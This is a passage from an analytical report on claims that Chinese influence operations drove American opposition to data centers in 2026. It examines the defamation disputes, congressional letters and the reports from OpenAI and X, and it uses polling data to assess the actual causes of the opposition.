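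A week later, O'Leary told Fox Business that the Chinese Communist Party was behind the backlash. He said his staff had looked into "the IP addresses" and found "two cells inside of Utah", Michigan Public reported. He identified the cells as Alliance for a Better Utah, a left-leaning nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that works for Democratic candidates.

An IP address identifies an internet connection and its rough location. A Utah address would show that a commenter on the Utah project was in the state, which is not suspicious in itself, and it can't show who paid them. Social networks don't normally reveal commenters' IP addresses to account owners, so it is unclear how O'Leary's staff could have got them.

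O'Leary repeated the accusation in at least ten media appearances, five of them on Fox, according to a later court complaint by Alliance for a Better Utah (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs. He called it "irrefutable fact" and said he had given federal law enforcement 90 pages of evidence. On several programs he held up a chart from his team's investigation, but the plaintiffs say the chart did not mention China.

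An Alliance employee told NPR that O'Leary had claimed the Chinese Communist Party was sending the group millions of dollars. NPR checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. That reported revenue is too small to include millions from China.

On 25 June, after receiving a legal demand from the people he had accused, O'Leary posted that he had "no evidence" that China or its Communist Party funded them. He has also offered no evidence for his claim that they were "proxies for the Chinese government", which could be true even if they were unpaid. Maria Bartiromo, who hosted the first interview, apologised the next day and said Fox knew of no evidence for the claims, according to KSL's *Another Utahn sues Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over defamation claims*. A Utah senator who had shared the accusation also apologised, saying "I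 was duped".

The Alliance, Elevate and their founders, Joshua Kanter and Gabrielle Finlayson, sued O'Leary and Fox News for defamation in July. Finlayson said O'Leary had torn down a reputation she had spent years building. Kanter described the "surreal position" of having to deny being a foreign agent, according to KPCW's *Utahns sue O’Leary, Fox News over ‘smear campaign’* (2026). By the plaintiffs' account, Finlayson had appeared in only one video about Stratos and Kanter had made no public statements, though both organisations had posted criticism and the Alliance had backed a residents' lawsuit.

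O'Leary's lawyer called the suit a "cash grab" and said he looked forward to obtaining the groups' financial records and communications. Fox said it had corrected the record on every program involved.

In September the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. American defamation law covers false statements of fact but protects opinion and obvious exaggeration. O'Leary's lawyers argued that no "reasonable viewer" would have taken his remarks as fact (Banta, 2026, *Kevin O’Leary argues no ‘reasonable viewer’ took his Chinese influence claims as fact*). That argument is awkward because O'Leary had called the same remarks irrefutable.

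A third person on O'Leary's list, Taylor Knuth, filed his own suit in October. Knuth had left his job as the Alliance's executive director on 2 April, more than a month before O'Leary named him on television. He says he lost his job leads after the television appearance. Neither case had a publicly known ruling by early December.

### Allegations of foreign money

Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, made a broader accusation in May at an event hosted by Breitbart News. He said opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money", meaning political spending by donors who don't have to identify themselves. He added that people who used to fight over climate change had moved on to data centers. That part is plausible, but American environmentalists who took up the issue would still be domestic opponents. The reports of his remarks mention no evidence of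 foreign money.

The idea was also popular among technology investors. The fund manager Gavin Baker said on the podcast All-In that it was starting "to feel or seem like" the Chinese Communist Party might be funding a campaign. NPR noted that many of the wealthy people promoting the theory had investments in AI.

On 18 May the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that mainly advocates for the cryptocurrency industry, published the report that most later accusers relied on. It described Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists allegedly backed by China as parts of one campaign against American AI. NPR found little direct evidence in the report that such a campaign existed or was having much effect. Several groups named in the report told the Washington Post that they had no Chinese funding or involvement.

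On 4 June Guthrie and two other Republican committee members wrote to the FBI director, Kash Patel, and to the leaders of the president's science and technology council, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, who is also a regular host of All-In. The three members cited evidence that "strongly suggests" foreign influence campaigns against American AI and asked for a briefing by 18 June, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* (2026).

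Guthrie's evidence was the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report and another from Power The Future, a right-leaning group, which alleged that billionaires with foreign ties were funding opposition through a network of nonprofits. *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) found that neither report established direct coordination between a foreign government and a particular American campaign. They relied on funding relationships, similar messages and shared ideology. Similar messages are weak evidence of coordination, since anyone who objects to data centers is likely to mention electricity and water.

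The letter made the reports seem more authoritative than they were. Power The Future's *House Republicans Launch Probe After PTF Exposes Foreign Anti-Data Center Campaigns* presented the letter as a result of the group's own work, and TechNet, a technology industry group, said the lawmakers had pointed to "compelling evidence". Readers who saw all of these could easily have thought a congressional committee had found something new.

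Guthrie also faced opposition to data centers in his own district. At least two counties there had passed one-year moratoriums, and a third, Meade, rejected a proposal after 3,000 people signed a petition, according to E&E News' *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home*. When asked on the day of Guthrie's letter whether he worried that China was funding the movement, President Trump said he did not, adding, "They do things to us, and we do things to them."

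### Responses to OpenAI's June report

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, gave one of the more careful responses to OpenAI's findings. The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) described the campaigns as attempts by "individuals in China" and said they had received "no authentic engagement". Moolenaar said Americans had legitimate questions about data centers and deserved answers. He also accused the Communist Party of trying to divide Americans through its United Front organizations, which cultivate support among people outside the party, and promised to keep investigating. He cited only OpenAI's report and openly published state media articles as specific evidence of Chinese activity.

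Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, wrote to the Justice Department on the same day, but his letter does not mention OpenAI. Cotton (2026) relied on the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report and on a 2023 New York Times investigation of Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai and funds left-wing nonprofits. Cotton wrote that various investigations had found the Chinese government to be the network's "ultimate paymaster", but gave no source. This is the most important claim in his argument, because if Singham is spending his own fortune on activists who share his sympathy for the Chinese government, Beijing isn't paying them, even if their work pleases it.

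Cotton also wrote that foreign-funded charities had reportedly given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups, with a "significant portion" going to groups driving the campaign against data centers. The $2 billion covers grants to advocacy groups in general. Cotton did not say how large the portion was, how much of it those groups had spent on data centers, or whether any of the donors were Chinese. He also objected to Senator Bernie Sanders's public panel on AI risk because two of the four speakers had ties to the Chinese government. He acknowledged that Americans had valid concerns about energy costs and natural resources.

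Lance Gooden and five other House Republicans did cite OpenAI in a third letter, which Rep. Gooden's office (2026) published on 21 July. They asked the Justice Department to check whether groups involved in AI policy were disclosing foreign money and whether any should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. That law applies to people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, party or other foreign client. It would cover an Ohio activist whom Beijing secretly paid, but not a social media team in China posing as Ohioans. OpenAI's report therefore gave the six Republicans a reason to worry about foreign influence, but it contained no example of the offense they wanted the department to look for.

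Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also went beyond OpenAI's findings when he told the Daily Caller News Foundation that they made concerns about foreign involvement "credible". He reasoned that foreign actors would naturally take an interest in a project of that size and prominence. OpenAI had found posts about electricity prices, and Levine's reasoning suggests a motive for targeting the project but does not show that anyone did.

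FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) made the most concrete proposals. It recommended sanctions on Chinese influence contractors and the officials who hire them, visa restrictions, and tighter export controls. It also recommended that Washington give targeted American companies intelligence to help them sue those contractors. Sanctions and lawsuits both require a named target, and OpenAI had not named the company it suspected. The Justice Department could ask OpenAI for the work reports that might identify the company, but neither Cotton nor Gooden's group proposed this, and both wanted investigators to start with American nonprofits.

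The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with OpenAI's research but opposed "groundless attacks or smears against China", the South China Morning Post reported. The embassy's stock reply, which addressed none of OpenAI's findings, added that Beijing wanted AI to be "a force for good and for all".

### Responses to X's announcement

X's August announcement drew a larger and more excited response. The table lists remarks that the Washington Free Beacon and Deseret News (2026) reported, along with any evidence that accompanied them.

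| Speaker | Claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Jared Moskowitz, Democratic congressman from Florida | China and other adversaries run psychological operations to divide Americans, and "it has been working" | X's announcement |
| Ted Cruz, Republican senator from Texas | Moskowitz's post is "true" | None of his own |
| Dave McCormick, Republican senator from Pennsylvania | China wants Americans "afraid to build" | None |
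| Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of Palantir | Many adversaries try to divide the country, with China perhaps the worst | X's announcement |
| Shaun Maguire, partner at the investment firm Sequoia | Negative feeling about data centers "started with China" | None |
| Sam Lyman, head of research at the Bitcoin Policy Institute | Beijing is magnifying anger in an otherwise "organic opposition movement" | Fake accounts, state media and American political networks |

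X published no view counts, so Moskowitz could not have learned from its announcement that the operation was working. Maguire's claim is about when the opposition began, and the dates don't support it. The posts Linvill recovered are from January 2026, but in August 2025 a Heatmap poll had already found voters evenly split on having a data center nearby. An earlier campaign could have escaped notice, but Maguire did not point to one.

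Lyman's remark is the most revealing because he wrote the report that Guthrie, Cotton and Gooden's group all relied on. He thinks Beijing made the opposition angrier but calls it otherwise organic, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that China caused it.

The Free Beacon argued that if China was using X to influence Americans, it was probably using TikTok, Facebook and other platforms too. Graphika's findings on ten platforms partly support this. The newspaper also used X's announcement to mock a Democratic pollster for calling the opposition organic, but 200 accounts with no known audience are weak evidence against her claim.

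The Trump administration had already dismantled teams including the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda. DiResta wrote that Sarah Rogers, the department's under secretary for public diplomacy, had leaked some of the center's old documents as proof that it had been involved in "censorship-by-proxy" in 2020, supposedly through DiResta's own election project. Rogers gave the documents to a pro-Trump influencer, who called them "nothingburgers".

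### The critics, and the case for investigating anyway

Richards argued in Tech Policy Press that linking dissent to a foreign power makes it easier to dismiss. His essay distinguishes disinformation (false content spread to deceive) from malinformation (true content spread to do harm). Guthrie spoke of a "disinformation campaign", but most of the foreign material in Alethea's report repeated accurate American journalism. Richards doubted that much of it even counted as malinformation, because the people sharing it had not exaggerated it or taken it out of context.

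Food & Water Watch called Guthrie's claims "disingenuous attacks" tied to large technology companies. Its policy director, Jim Walsh, said the opposition came from rising energy bills, water use in places already in drought, and pollution from fossil fuels. The group campaigns for moratoriums, so it has as much interest in that explanation as O'Leary had in his.

Andy Masley has no such interest, since he generally defends data centers against environmental criticism. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) reviewed the main reports and concluded that they mostly showed ineffective bot farms, unfriendly state media and a billionaire funding fringe groups. He thought ordinary local opposition dwarfed all of these.

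Masley also expected that his college classmates in 2011 would have been furious, without any help from China, at a new industry that was associated with billionaires, produced significant emissions and put up huge buildings using as much power as a city. US electricity use had grown little since then, so few projects had tested those attitudes before data centers. Masley is speculating about people he knew, but his argument is a useful reply to anyone who thinks the backlash is too large to be homegrown. Foreign accounts could still have made a predictable backlash slightly worse.

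Some people who blamed China also warned against using its involvement to dismiss residents' concerns. Chris Stewart, the former congressman who thought the true number of accounts was probably 200,000, told the Deseret News that developers can't tell residents that China has duped everyone and that none of their concerns are real. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, who wants supporters of data centers to explain the centers' benefits better, said it was an overstatement to claim that the Communist Party was driving the social media debate.

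The operations still deserve attention. AEI's *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* granted that the campaign seemed to have had little effect but treated it as part of a concerted effort to undermine American technology. The best argument for investigating failed operations is that the people behind them can try again. A contractor that loses 59 accounts has lost very little and may learn from the experience. As DiResta pointed out, such networks stay small partly because someone keeps disrupting them. Secret payments deserve attention for a different reason, which is that a group that hides a foreign government's money deceives its neighbors even if it loses every vote.

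An investigation could also protect people from false accusations. NPR needed only one group's tax documents to make O'Leary's story about millions of dollars look absurd. The Justice Department can obtain bank records that reporters can't, and publicly clearing a group would help people like Kanter and Finlayson. But an open-ended investigation that never reports its findings would leave every group on the list under suspicion.

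### What had happened by December

No public account has emerged of the briefing Guthrie wanted by 18 June, or of any findings from Moolenaar's committee. Gooden's letter cites a 29 June Fox News report that the Justice Department had begun a grand jury investigation of Singham's funding of left-wing groups. A grand jury hears prosecutors' evidence in secret and decides whether to bring charges, so an investigation alone does not establish that the Chinese government supplied the money or that any of it paid for protests against data centers.

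The claim also came up in the midterm campaigns. In August, Tommy Tuberville, the Republican nominee for governor of Alabama, told a business conference that "we're getting a lot of negative propaganda from China". His Democratic opponent, Doug Jones, was campaigning for a one-year moratorium on data centers. Alabama Daily News (2026) reported Tuberville's remark alongside X's announcement. The article summarised the announcement as Chinese bot farms "fueling Americans' distrust" of data centers, but X had said only that the posts "could manipulate" the debate. Tuberville spoke before the announcement, so he can't have based his remark on it.

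Two weeks after the election, Catenacci (2026) revived the funding allegation in *China-Tied Socialist Group Behind ‘Citizens’ Who Blocked $1.6B ‘Racist’ Data Center*, which reported that a small coalition had blocked a project near Atlanta with help from a local chapter of the Party for Socialism and Liberation. The Bitcoin Policy Institute calls this party the political arm of Singham's network. Masley also accepts that groups that share some leaders with the party helped stop data centers in one or two places, along with many angry residents.

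This is more serious than a cartoon nobody saw, because the activists were real and the project did not go ahead. But to show that China paid for the result, someone would have to trace money from the Chinese government to Singham, then to the party, and then to the Georgia campaign. To show that China caused it, they would also have to show that the project would have gone ahead if the chapter had not helped the campaign.

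## What surveys and local politics show about the causes of opposition

Opposition to data centers was growing fast before the fake accounts posted about them in January 2026, and it kept growing after X suspended the accounts that Linvill found. It is also strong in states that PJM's auctions don't affect. Surveys can't show where each person first came across an argument, but the survey results, the dates and the accounts' tiny audience make it very unlikely that the operation caused the opposition.

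### Why the polls differ

Journalists covering X's announcement often cited a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area. The figure had been 49% in February and March. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, the center surveyed 1,320 adult citizens from 16 June to 19 July, a little earlier than the "early August" date in news stories.

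The higher figure in Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71%, is older still. Gallup published it in May but did the survey from 2 to 18 March, at about the time of Annenberg's spring survey, which found 49% opposed and 21% in favor. The most likely explanation for the difference is the choice of answers. Gallup's question, which Jones (2026) quotes in full, offered two degrees of favor and two of opposition, while Annenberg also let people say that they neither supported nor opposed the idea. Among those who took a side, opponents made up 70% in Annenberg's survey and 72% in Gallup's.

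YouGov's figures are lower because it asked about the country. In late August, 24% of Americans called new data centers good for the country and 47% called them bad, Axios reported. People object more to a data center near them. *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (Draeger, 2026) cites Economist/YouGov results in which 48% called data centers bad for the country but 60% opposed one in their own community. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports the same pattern among 2,702 registered voters in April. Of these, 53% opposed building data centers nationally, 65% in their local area, and almost three quarters on property near their homes.

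Mentioning AI made little difference in that survey. Opposition to building data centers nationally was 55% when the question mentioned AI and 51% when it didn't, and the local figures barely changed. A data center's stated purpose seems to matter more. In an August survey of 2,007 adults for ITIF, majorities supported data centers for online banking or video streaming, but support dropped for those used to train AI models.

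The most recent poll, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, surveyed 1,045 likely voters from 15 to 17 November. Rasmussen found less opposition than most pollsters, but its figure also rose, from 52% in July to 57%.

Many people hold these opinions without knowing much about the subject. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed Americans from 20 to 26 January, 25% had heard a lot about data centers, 50% a little and 25% nothing. In the spring, when Navigator Research offered "an equal mix of good or bad" and "not sure" as answers, most people chose one of the two. Such views are easier to change than views on abortion or guns, so a campaign with a large audience might well have changed some.

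### The reasons people give

The fake accounts focused on electricity bills. Whether bills appear to be the main reason for opposition depends on how pollsters ask. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports that 67% of 6,872 registered voters surveyed by the advisory firm Milltown Partners cited rising energy bills. But when Gallup asked opponents in April to give their reasons in their own words, only 15% mentioned higher utility bills, while 18% mentioned water use and 18% mentioned energy use, Pluribus News reported. The results probably differ because many people worry about bills when a pollster brings them up, but fewer think of them first.

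The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a June survey of about 3,200 adults, found that the words opponents used most were "water", "resources" and "environment". Close to 80% of opponents said they had been influenced by all five factors the survey listed, which included quality of life and the local economy.

Voters were also worried about electricity before the posts appeared. When Change Research asked voters about data centers in March 2025, nearly a third of the substantive written answers mentioned energy demand. One respondent wrote that data centers in Texas were "hogging electricity" from a fragile grid. In December 2025, a month before the posts, 65% of voters told Change Research they were very concerned about the effect on energy prices.

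Democrats are more opposed than Republicans, but most surveys find majorities of both against a local data center. Annenberg found that 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents were opposed. The parties differ more in how strongly they object. In Gallup's survey, 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were strongly opposed. An exception is a July poll for Politico, in which 53% of Harris voters but only 33% of Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026).

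Living close to a data center has little effect on people's views, according to Pew Research Center (2026). In the Milltown survey, 8% of opponents said they knew of a data center near their home, as Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) correctly reported. Fortune's headline misstated this as only 8% who "actually live near" one. Pew found that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data center, and many of them presumably don't realise it.

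This leaves some room for outside influence, because people who have never noticed a data center must have formed their opinions from news, social media or conversation. Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch, which monitors opposition to projects, has a different explanation. He told Fortune that people far from any site see data centers as the embodiment of AI, and that "what they oppose is AI." This may explain some of the opposition, but it doesn't explain the recent growth well. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points between spring and summer, while expectations about AI's effect on the country stayed about the same. People who used AI heavily were almost as opposed as people who never used it.

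### What residents and officials did

Opponents were already delaying or blocking data center projects on a large scale before the January posts. Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects worth $130 billion that they delayed or blocked in the first three months of 2026, which was close to the total value for all of 2025. Companies had noticed the opposition by late 2025, when Meta spent more than $6 million on advertisements in eight states and Washington, D.C., about the benefits of data centers.

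Fortune reported in June that local officials had proposed just over 120 moratoriums in 38 states. TNW put the number of moratoriums at over 500 by August. Two months of growth probably can't explain such a large difference, so the two outlets may define moratoriums differently, but both describe a movement across most of the country.

In November, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and sided against data centers in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, approved outright bans. Four others banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments.

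Politicians in both parties have backed limits on data center construction. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, approved a one-year statewide moratorium, and Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, supported a pause, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, said his rules had stopped about 1,800 projects. He told the state's utility commission and grid operator to protect residents from the cost of new infrastructure and suggested banning data centers in rural areas.

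The day after X's announcement, Fox News asked Abbott whether China was driving the concerns about data centers. He said China was trying to influence the debate but that his restrictions had nothing to do with that effort. "I've done it by listening to and working with constituents," he said. His answer is only modest evidence, because no governor would want to admit that Chinese propaganda had changed his policy, and Abbott can't know where every constituent got an opinion. But the constituents he described live near planned sites and have their own reasons to object. Jim Prosser, a former head of corporate communications at Twitter, told Axios that if Abbott and Hochul agree on something, "it's probably not a Chinese psyop".

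### Did the January posts cause the opposition?

If the posts had caused the opposition, there should have been little of it before January and a marked increase soon afterward. Several pollsters have asked the same question more than once, so this can be checked. Heatmap's figures come from Gizmodo and, for August 2026, TechRadar. YouGov's figures combine the negative answers to a question about data centers' effect on the country. YouGov (2025) put the question to 10,181 adults in December, and YouGov (2026) repeated it with 7,786 in July. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports Pew's second survey, of 10,548 adults.

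| Poll and question | Before January 2026 | January 2026 | After January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research: oppose in local area | 26% (March 2025), 52% (December) | | 65% (April) |
| Heatmap: oppose near home | 42% (August 2025) | | 51% (February), 71% (May), 75% (August) |
| YouGov: negative effect on the country | 32% (December 2025) | | 49% (July) |
| Politico: oppose within three miles | | 28% | 50% (October) |
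| Pew: mostly bad for home energy costs | | 38% | 50% (July and August) |

The Change Research figures are the most useful because they include two surveys from before the posts. Opposition doubled in the nine months to December 2025, rising about 3 points a month. It rose another 13 points over the next four months, at about the same rate, so the trend doesn't show when the fake accounts were active.

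Heatmap's polls are the best support for the claim that the posts increased opposition, since most of the growth in opposition they recorded came after January. But opposition was still only 51% in February, just after the posts, and then rose 20 points by May. X had probably suspended the accounts in January, so few people could have seen their posts in March or April. Something else must have caused most of that rise. More Americans were hearing about data centers as projects spread and politicians took sides, though none of these polls can separate the effects of these causes.

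The posts were about electricity bills, so if they had changed many minds, the belief that data centers raise bills should have spread faster than other complaints. In Pew's surveys, it spread more slowly. Between January and the summer, the share of Americans who thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs rose 12 points, compared with 15 points for the environment and 19 points for the quality of life of people nearby. The test is imperfect because some of the posts may have appeared before Pew's first survey in late January, and anyone they had already persuaded would be counted in the starting figure.

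The posts' audience was also far too small to explain a 12-point rise in national opposition, and Americans had more prominent sources for the same arguments. Politico counted 579 campaign ads that mentioned data centers in competitive races for Congress and governor, nearly all of them negative. That is more than six times the number of posts Linvill found, and campaigns pay to have their ads seen. Most of the ads probably aired too late to explain the growth in opposition in the spring, but they help explain why the issue stayed prominent.

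The geography of opposition also gives little support to the claim that the posts caused it. Several of the posts linked to news about PJM's auction, which has no direct effect on bills in Texas or Oregon. Yet 57% of Texas voters opposed a data center in their community in an August survey by the Texas Politics Project, and VanderHart (2026) reported that two-thirds of Oregon voters supported a temporary block on new AI data centers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026) reported that six in ten likely voters in Pennsylvania, which is in PJM's region, opposed building data centers. The three questions differed, but the results don't suggest that opposition is unusually strong where the posts were most relevant.

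The November ballot measures fit the posts' subject better, since 21 of the 41 were in Ohio, another PJM state. But Ohio also has more than 200 data centers, and its residents were paying PJM's higher capacity prices regardless of the posts. Fake accounts and real residents may both have focused on the PJM region because prices rose there.

### What the polls could have missed

None of these surveys could detect a small effect. Annenberg's margin of error is 3.5 points, and one point represents about 2.5 million adults. An undiscovered operation could therefore have changed the minds of hundreds of thousands of people without visibly affecting the results, though there is no evidence that one did.

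Other platforms are the most obvious place to look. The data center team had a detailed plan for Facebook, and no one has published what came of it. Graphika had been tracking opposition to data centers on platforms including Facebook, Bluesky and TikTok for a year when its analyst Dina Sadek told WIRED that Americans were leading the online conversation. That makes a large foreign campaign on those platforms less likely, but a few well-run accounts in local groups would be harder to notice.

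China-linked accounts could matter most in a single town, where a few hundred votes can decide a ballot measure. No one seems to have systematically searched local records for signs of their influence.

Pollsters could ask people where they heard that data centers raise bills, but the answers would be of limited use. People forget where they heard things, and someone fooled by a fake account posing as an Ohio mother would sincerely say they heard it from another parent in Ohio.

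In Pew Research Center's January survey, 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centers thought the centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little (*Views of data centers’ impact are more negative*). Hearing more may have made people more negative, or people who were already worried about their bills may have paid more attention. Even if hearing more did change their minds, Pew's figures don't show whether they heard about data centers from a fake account, a newspaper, a town meeting or a neighbor.
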